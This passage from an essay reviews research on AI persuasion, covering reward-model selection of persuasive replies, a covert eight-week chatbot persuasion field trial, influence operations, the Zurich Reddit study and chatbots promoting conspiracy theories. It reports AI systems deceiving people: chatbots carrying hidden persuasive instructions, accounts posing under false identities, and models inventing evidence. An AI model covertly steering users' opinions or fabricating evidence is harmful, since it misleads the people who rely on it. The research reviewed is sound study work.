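Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the person reading it. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards in the largest commercial models would not stop someone who did this with a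 small one. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain.

The researchers also estimated that the best combination of all these features would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. These are large effects for a conversation of about nine minutes.

### Tailoring and emotion

People have often feared that AI could use personal data, such as a voter's age, party and worries, to find the argument that would persuade that voter. Some early results pointed this way. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But people can rate a message as persuasive without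 changing their minds.

Studies that measured whether people changed their minds have found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party. No method increased persuasion by more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing the tailoring did not significantly reduce persuasion, and Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

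Tailoring arguments can help only if different people need different ones, and most people seem to respond to much the same arguments. Conversation may also make tailoring partly redundant, because a voter worried about hospital waiting times will probably mention them, and a chatbot with no personal data on that voter can still respond. These experiments therefore measure what personal data adds to an ordinary conversation, which seems to be very little.

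Emotional and psychological techniques did worse than facts at changing opinions. Of the eight strategies in the *Levers* study, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences before making a case, were both less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Vargiu and Nai note that when Lin's team analysed 27 strategies in their election chatbots, emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive than facts. Human persuaders in the contest with experts also gained nothing by relying on stories, values or sympathetic questions instead of facts.

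The best evidence that factual material matters comes from experiments in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. This instruction reduced the gap between people who had talked to chatbots arguing for opposing sides from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Random assignment is more reliable than comparing strategies that chatbots chose themselves, because a chatbot may use emotional appeals only when a conversation is going badly. However, a chatbot that has to avoid facts may also become vague or repetitive, which could explain part of the reduction.

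Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction as the *Levers* study but found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, it made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Newer models might already use plenty of facts without being told, which would explain a lack of benefit but not a loss. So it seems unsafe to assume that asking a model for more facts will always make it more persuasive.

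### Limiting AI to human speed

If facts are so effective, AI may be more persuasive than humans simply because it can produce more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by trying to make humans more like the AI and the AI more like humans.

First they invited the debaters back, and 43 came. For two sessions of four hours, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (This starting figure is larger than the 4.6 in the table because the table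 uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

The researchers then made the AI reply about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, who had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words. With these limits, the AI's effect dropped by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0, with a range of uncertainty from −1.7 to 1.6.

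The researchers assigned the limit on speed and length at random, so it is clear that the limit made the AI less persuasive. It is less clear that this happened because the AI made fewer factual claims. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, but people also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood. However, these two ratings fell only about half as much as people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned.

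The number of claims alone can't easily explain the tie. The debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation after coaching, a 54% increase, which implies a total of about 4.6, far fewer than the limited AI's 12. If claims explained the whole 4.2-point difference between the two versions of the AI, and every doubling of claims had the same effect, the limited AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points. It didn't beat them, even though its conversations were also longer. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something else that the count leaves out.

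### Why the link with claims doesn't settle the cause

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with persuasive effect across 13 conditions, including human persuaders and various AI models, with and without the speed limit. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions. In the *Levers* study, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

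Even a link this close doesn't prove causation, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. The conditions with the most claims also had the longest messages and the fastest replies, and most of them used the newest AI models. Any of these could have contributed, and 13 averages are too few to separate their effects. Similarly, the numbers of libraries and burglaries in 13 towns might track each other almost perfectly, because large towns have more of both.

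Individual conversations provide more data but bring another problem. Curious people ask more questions, which leads the persuader to make more claims, and their curiosity may also make them readier to change their minds. The researchers found that the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of words did, which counts against the idea that length alone is persuasive. A decisive experiment would randomly assign chatbots to make 5, 15 or 35 claims while keeping message length and speed the same.

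If claims do cause the effect, they could do so in different ways. Each claim might add a little weight to the case, a long list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The last possibility is the most worrying, because a persuader could then persuade people by adding filler. It gets some support from the finding that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

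### Signing petitions and giving money

Signing a petition takes more effort than changing an answer on an opinion scale. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation. A conversation with AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers compared these increases with the results of other randomised studies of petitions, including studies of face-to-face canvassing, and found them similar or larger in many cases.

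The second experiment compared eight strategies. The information instruction from the *Levers* study was among the best at changing opinions of the petition but the worst at getting signatures, with an increase of 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. The emotional strategy fell between the information instruction and those two techniques. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques as it went along, got the most signatures, with an increase of 23.7 points.

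Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, and concluded that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to what people will do. The warning is sensible, but the absence of a correlation is weak evidence for it because eight strategies, like the 13 conditions, are a small sample. The measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any link harder to detect.

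Their explanation for the difference is more convincing. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone who already agrees with a petition needs a reason to open the website now, rather than more reasons to agree. AI can apparently both change opinions and prompt supporters to sign, but prompting supporters is closer to getting them to the polls than to winning an argument.

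The result was similar for charitable donations. In the last of their experiments with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, though slightly more people also gave something. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give, neither effect was detectable.

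The AI used information here too, but it was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. Arguments about how serious a problem is may change what people think of it, whereas evidence that their own donation will help gives them a reason to act. These experiments therefore suggest that presenting many facts about an issue is a poor way to change behaviour, but they don't show that facts are useless for this.

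### Is emotionally compelling reasoning the danger?

In most of these experiments, chatbots that used evidence changed political opinions more than chatbots that used stories and feelings, which suggests that the main danger is not AI overwhelming people emotionally. Emotional appeals did persuade people to sign petitions, but so did every other strategy. The AI models that beat champion debaters had been instructed to provide information, and they used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

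This doesn't make emotion harmless. Counting factual claims ignores how they make people feel, so a claim that a hospital sent a dying child home counts the same as one about its parking charges. A persuader who chooses 30 upsetting facts is using evidence and emotion together. Short conversations between strangers about public policy also can't test the influence of the companion Barnes described, which would come from a bond built over months. The evidence covers what currently works in about ten minutes of text, where emotional attachment probably matters least.

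But it does change what people should look out for. Advice to be wary of emotive language would offer little protection against a chatbot that is polite, patient and full of statistics. Facts can also be cited for almost any mainstream political position, so this kind of persuasion doesn't depend on having a good case. This supports the first premise for ordinary political disagreements, though not yet for extreme or absurd conclusions. This kind of persuasion is also difficult to resist by thinking harder, because 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation is about one every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them.

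## Does AI persuade people in ordinary life?

The argument's third premise is that AI-generated arguments reach many people in ordinary life. Most laboratory experiments can't test this, because the researchers paid people to talk with the AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside a study, a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it.

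### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were too clumsy to go unnoticed, but a company could give its chatbot a subtler instruction. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what such an instruction might achieve.

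They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and most of the other features of the commercial ones, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. In total, 4,423 people enrolled. For four weeks the researchers paid them to plan trips, check political claims and do other tasks with the chatbot, so that they would get used to it and perhaps come to trust it. Then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

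- **Stealth persuasion.** 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
- **No persuasion.** 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- **Overt persuasion.** 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

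The chatbot's hidden instruction was to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and everyday questions about work and money give the chatbot chances to bring it up. It is also a policy that an AI company might want to promote; Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that studies it.

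The openings were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. People the chatbot was trying to persuade to support basic income had an average of 3.0 such conversations, and those it was trying to turn against it had 1.8. Overall, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations.

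Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people's views 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, compared with people whose chatbot had no instruction to persuade them. One overt conversation moved them 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a referendum, the effect was 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the overt conversation.

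### Why the hidden instruction did so little

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had received at least one argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, Velez and colleagues can estimate its effect on the people it reached by dividing the average effect by that share:

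0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect either. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more than the other group's.

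The same two models were more persuasive in a separate test before the launch, moving opinions of basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in ordinary paid conversations. A stealth conversation typically contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an overt one, so the chatbot had little room for the facts that seem to make AI persuasive in the laboratory.

Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read two sentences about basic income a month earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14. This is only suggestive, since these people were not randomly selected. The laboratory studies found that roughly 40% of an effect remained after a month,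 and at that rate the overt effect of 0.36 would have dropped to about 0.14. The tenfold gap may therefore exaggerate the difference in lasting influence. A survey planned for four weeks later might have settled this, but the researchers cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

A smaller test on the same service gave a more worrying result. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbots of about half of the 4,423 participants to defend the effects of social media on mental health. They instructed the other chatbots to give both sides. The instructions applied only when a participant brought up social media, and the researchers paid participants to do so. The one-sided chatbots moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations.

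| Test | How the subject came up | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction on basic income, eight weeks | The chatbot waited for an opening | 0.034 |
| Hidden instruction on social media, nine days | Researchers paid participants to discuss it | 0.17 |
| One overt conversation on basic income | The chatbot raised it during a survey | 0.36 |

The rows differ in subject, length and comparison group, so the table can't isolate what causes the different results. But it shows that an undisclosed bias can change opinions when people discuss the subject. A chatbot with a hidden opinion may be a much bigger problem on questions users ask than on those it has to bring up itself.

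The social media effect faded to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. One of the more durable changes was in what people believed about the evidence. Eight weeks later, those who had talked to the one-sided chatbot were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. This effect is small, but beliefs of this kind make up a shared understanding of the facts.

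### How much the field experiment can show

The estimate of 0.034 standard deviations is uncertain, with a 95% range from just below zero to 0.069. The researchers call it statistically significant because they had registered in advance a one-sided test, which can detect movement only in the intended direction. On the referendum question, the range was from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect or with one large enough to decide a close vote. None of the seven weekly surveys detected any effect. The experiment is good evidence that eight weeks of this treatment had little effect, but it doesn't establish the exact size of that effect.

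Some features of the design made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and then steered everyone towards economics. They also picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. Velez and colleagues would expect even less persuasion on abortion or immigration, where people have firmer views. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the service and immigration in 0.3%, so a chatbot would rarely have had a chance to change anyone's mind on either issue.

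Other features of the study made persuasion harder. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks when the persuasion began, and the consent form had told them that they might see persuasive information. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's instruction restrained and didn't use post-training to make the models more persuasive. A determined company could relax all of these limits, but its efforts would also be harder to hide, because participants noticed even this mild version. The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it.

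Velez and colleagues argue that this would make covert persuasion commercially costly. It might, but the differences were only about 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The stealth group also trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Because the researchers paid participants to keep using the chatbot, the experiment can't show whether dissatisfied users would have left.

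### The 2026 midterm elections

Any campaign in the November 2026 US midterm elections could buy access to models that can out-argue champion debaters. Tadepalli looked for signs that the models had mattered and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of the spending. But the Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that the Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had changed many minds.

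This is weak evidence, even if the conclusion is right. An election result doesn't show what would have happened without the advertisements, and the Republicans might have lost by more. Polling errors are no better, because polls can also miss when supporters of one party don't answer or when pollsters misjudge who will vote. If the advertisements gained the Republicans half a point, but the polls missed four points of Democratic support for unrelated reasons, the outcome would look the same. A poll also already includes the effect of any advertisements that voters saw before answering it.

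Most of this spending also had little to do with argument. In the Texas Senate primary, for example, Ken Paxton's campaign made a 40-second video that showed his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett (Deseret News, 2026). AI made the video cheaper to produce, but an obviously fabricated dance isn't evidence of whether AI's arguments are persuasive. Labels on such videos may put voters off. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, and voters trusted the labelled videos significantly less.

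Text-message chatbots are a better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that use campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used one because he wanted more voters to feel that someone was listening. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in the campaign texting business expected a revolution, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI wouldn't improve.

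The only response figures available support the second group. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That means perhaps 2 or 3 of every 1,000 people targeted had a long exchange. These figures measure the chatbot's reach, but not whether it changed any votes. To test that, the campaign would have had to leave out a random part of its list and compare those voters with the rest afterwards.

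People had similar fears before the 2024 presidential election, mostly about fake images and false claims. PolitiFact concluded that the expected flood of AI-generated misinformation never came. People spread plenty of false claims about voting machines and mail-in ballots, but they used familiar methods such as text posts and old pictures taken out of context. This suggests that a shortage of persuasive material had not been holding propagandists back.

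### Multiplying reach by effect

The response rate makes it possible to see how a strong effect in the laboratory could almost vanish in a campaign:

effect on everyone targeted = share who take part × effect on those who take part

Suppose that a campaign's chatbot is as persuasive as the overt conversation about basic income, which shifted 21 percentage points of support, and that 1.7% of voters reply:

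0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points

(The match with the 0.36 standard deviations above is a coincidence.) If only 14% of the laboratory effect carries over to real life, the result drops to about 0.05 percentage points. On a list of 100,000 voters, that would mean about 50 changed votes instead of about 360.

These numbers come from three different studies, and nobody has measured them together. The 21-point effect was measured a few minutes after paid participants discussed a policy few of them had thought much about. The 1.7% comes from a single campaign. The 14% is the median estimate from 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whom Chen and colleagues asked how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, which would put the final result anywhere between 0.004 and 0.2 points. Voters who answer a chatbot may also be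 easier or harder to persuade than those who ignore it. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which factor is small.

Chen and colleagues also tried to recruit people themselves, with advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Across three ways of recruiting people (with payment, without payment, and through a panel of survey participants), the researchers estimated that winning one vote with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. Simon cites this estimate when he describes AI persuasion as "dirt cheap", at least in theory.

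The comparison depends heavily on one assumption. The researchers supposed that the chatbots would keep their full effect outside the survey but that the videos would keep only 1%, the lowest answer any expert gave. If the videos keep 14% instead, and nothing else changes, each vote costs about $7:

$100 × (1 ÷ 14) ≈ $7

By that figure, video advertising would be far cheaper than the chatbot. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but it seems premature to say AI has made it cheaper to win votes.

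### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda care less about rules than campaigns do, and they have tried AI for years. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, in 2024, covered five. None rated above 2 on the six-step Breakout Scale, which describes how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli calls such operations "*hilariously* ineffective". Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

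Some later operations looked stronger, although their ratings can mislead. OpenAI put one Russian operation in Category 3 in October 2024, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. Yet by August 2025 its main account on X had 172 followers, and no post had more than four reposts. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them.

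A clear exception came in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America. It rated the operation Category 5, the highest level of any it had disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The operators used an invented person called Mia Clark to run a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center. The institute employed real people in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operation mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation, and some of its false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

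AI played a modest part in this operation. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. They did use it to fake leaked documents, but much of what the institute published was research by its unwitting employees. The operation spread because of a plausible institution, local staff and forgeries, all of which propagandists had before AI. It could still do harm, but it isn't an example of AI persuading the public with better arguments.

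An Iranian operation that OpenAI banned at the same time depended more on AI text. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to edit and pitch articles under their names, and real media outlets published nearly 100 of them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention. This difference is consistent with reach being important, since the articles benefited from the existing readers and credibility of the outlets that published them. Russian operators had tried something similar with the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that they promoted until OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed it in August.

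OpenAI can only report operations that used its models and that it caught, and the most skilful operators may be the least likely to get caught. The Breakout Scale measures how far a message travels, so even a Category 5 operation might not have changed anyone's opinion of Ukraine. Some of the evidence of success, including claims that news outlets had picked up false stories, comes from what operators told their superiors, and they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The reports show that AI has not made mass persuasion easy for the governments that OpenAI catches, but they can't rule out less noticeable successes.

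### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a rare test of AI arguments on people who did not know they were in a study. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers had GPT-4o reply from several anonymous accounts. They scrapped the study after the test became public in 2025 and caused an outcry.

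Linch reports that the accounts performed at the 98th percentile of real users. In an earlier test, contractors paid by OpenAI rated arguments that the same model wrote in the style of this forum, and their ratings put the model at about the 78th percentile. So the AI did better on the real forum than in the test, which is the opposite of what happened with basic income.

The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks this is a reason to take the result more seriously, since anyone who uses AI for illegitimate persuasion will probably lie too. That is a fair point about what dishonest operators could achieve. But the false identities make the result poor evidence of how persuasive AI's arguments are, because nobody can tell how many people were persuaded by the reasoning and how many by a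 false personal story.

A percentile also doesn't measure how far opinions moved or how long the change lasted. It ranks the accounts against other users, many of whom may have replied hastily. Most importantly, the people on this forum had asked for counterarguments. They were already paying attention, which a campaign has to win, and they were at least somewhat willing to be wrong. The test therefore suggests that AI can persuade people in a real setting when they seek out counterarguments, which the audiences for most political messages don't do.

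### Scarce attention and little demand

Sceptics think the difference between the laboratory and ordinary life is permanent, or at least hard to remove. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments trust the AI by default and let it write long, coherent paragraphs, whereas few people do either for a stranger on the internet.

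People already had plenty of political arguments to read before AI could produce good ones in unlimited numbers, and many avoid politics when they can. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. The people who raise politics are probably those who follow it most closely, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

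There is good evidence that people pay limited attention to persuasive messages, but weaker evidence that they would resist those messages if they did pay attention. In the field experiment, the overt conversation moved both supporters and opponents of basic income, so participants weren't very resistant once they were talking. But they knew that a university was running the study and that nothing depended on their answers, so they had little reason to resist. A voter who gets a text from a party she dislikes may read it with suspicion.

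Forethought's October 2026 estimate puts AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. It is a judgement based on these same observations, not a measurement. The experiments alone would put AI at or above the professional level, but Linch, "with moderate uncertainty", gives more weight to an overall impression of how little AI persuasion is visible in the world. The estimate covers persuasion in the broad sense, so it doesn't imply that the experiments are wrong about debates.

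### Could the effects grow?

Getting people's attention is much less of an obstacle when they bring their own questions to a chatbot. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics every week. The estimate comes from a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats and a company that sells AI marketing, both of which benefit if campaigns think chatbots matter. Even if the estimate is right, it amounts to only one question a week for every 400 of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States.

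How a chatbot answers those questions may matter more than how many there are. A search engine returns a list of pages, but a chatbot gives a direct answer. When a NOTUS reporter asked ChatGPT about the record on crime of Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, it summarised his critics' case against him. Someone who asks such a question wants information rather than a debate, and may not look any further. The social media test suggests that a hidden slant would have some effect in such cases. Rob Flaherty, a former deputy manager of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, expects chatbots to have more political influence than sceptics think and less than enthusiasts do, which seems a reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

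Small effects might also accumulate. Suppose that a chatbot gives someone the same push every month, and that 40% of any earlier effect survives each further month. The total then approaches a limit:

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 times a single push

Under this model, years of repetition have less than twice the effect of one month. But the model may underestimate how much of the effect lasts, since the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues still found after ten months are far more than would remain after a loss of 60% every month. If each exposure has a small permanent effect, these effects could add up over the years. The weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no sign that the effect grew, but they covered only eight weeks, and most participants had encountered the argument a few times at most. A test of accumulation would need many more exposures over a much longer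 period.

Past evidence may also be a poor guide to stronger systems. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a sufficiently capable AI could target a person, their allies and their social media, and might influence nearly everything they see. Competition for attention would then no longer protect people, because they would have no source of information free of the AI's influence. This is a gap in the sceptics' case, which rests on chatbots that have to compete with everything else for attention. But the scenario requires AI to have far more control over what people see than the chatbots in these studies had, and greater skill at argument would not provide that control.

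A chatbot's effect on everyone targeted depends on both how persuasive it is and how many people it reaches. If it became twice as persuasive and shifted support by 42 points among the 1.7% who reply, the effect on everyone targeted would rise from 0.36 points to 0.71. If it were no more persuasive than now but reached 17% of the people targeted, the effect would be 3.6 points.

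## Do true arguments have an advantage over false ones?

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that AI can argue as persuasively for false conclusions as for true ones. The optimistic alternative is a truth advantage, meaning that arguments for true conclusions tend to persuade better than arguments for false ones.

Suppose that a share *p* of AI conversations argue for something true, and each moves the listener *t* points towards the truth. The rest argue for something false, and each moves the listener *f* points away from it. The average movement towards the truth is then

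*p* × *t* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

This is positive when *p* is larger than *f* ÷ (*t* + *f*). If true and false arguments are equally persuasive, beliefs improve only when more than half of the conversations argue for the truth, so the outcome depends on who runs the chatbots and what they want. If true arguments are twice as persuasive, the share arguing for the truth only needs to be more than a third.

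### Weapons that favour whoever is right

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a well-known case for the optimistic view, that true arguments have an advantage, in his Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone, from asymmetric weapons, which work better for whoever is right. Violence is symmetric because a punch hurts just as much whoever throws it. Documentaries are symmetric too. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, the side that is right wins "by coincidence", about half the time. Alexander thinks logical debate is asymmetric because the side that is right has better evidence to show.

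Alexander claims that true arguments have an advantage in logical debate only under ideal conditions, which he admits may never occur. He lists some minimum requirements for a productive debate. Two people must want to talk, respect each other, keep to the subject and have no audience to impress. They should also be able to look up simple facts, and each must accept that the other might be right. A private conversation with a polite chatbot that persuades with facts meets several of these requirements better than most political arguments do. But few people will look anything up when a new claim arrives every 23 seconds, and the conversation fails the requirement that each side accept the other might be right, because the operator has already chosen the chatbot's conclusion.

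In a later essay, Alexander asks whether the asymmetry could sometimes favor the wrong side. His worry comes from research on cultural evolution, in which useful customs spread without anyone understanding why they work. For example, a slow way of preparing a root vegetable may remove a poison without anyone in the village knowing it, so a visitor who argued for a quicker recipe would probably win the debate.

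### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provided the best early evidence for the optimists. In the study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes trying to talk most of them out of the belief, and discussed something else with the rest. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27% of those who heard the arguments dropped below the midpoint of the scale. In the second, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group.

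Two months after the first experiment, the effect had not measurably faded, whereas the effects on political attitudes had shrunk by more than half within a month. Even people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by about 6 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that similar conversations reduced belief in fraud in the 2020 US election among Republicans who had endorsed such claims.

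These experiments show that evidence can change the beliefs of people whom many psychologists had considered almost immune to it. They can't show that true arguments persuade better, because the chatbot never argued for the false side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments for both sides on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory and rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale, which left room for belief to rise or fall. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for the theory or against it.

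| Model | Shift towards the theory when promoting it | Shift away from it when debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

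The instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence in every row of the table except the third. Under those conditions, the models had no consistent truth advantage. After GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

In the first experiment, participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest that its claims were more surprising. People usually know the official account of an event, but the supposed evidence for a cover-up may be new to them. If novelty explains the difference, the advantage of false theories should shrink as people hear them more often.

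True arguments produced large changes of mind more often than false ones did. In the first experiment, debunking a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promoting one moved 7% that far. The false arguments more often led people to find a theory somewhat plausible than to feel sure of it.

All the participants were undecided at the start, so the results don't show that a chatbot could convince someone who firmly rejects a theory. They also don't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them at the end of the session. The lasting effect of debunking might reflect an advantage of true arguments that takes weeks to appear, but testing this would mean leaving people misled for weeks.

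### A quiz with known answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions with checkable answers, including trivia and short-term forecasts. Participants earned money for correct answers. Each question had two options, and a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus, argued for the right one or the wrong one.

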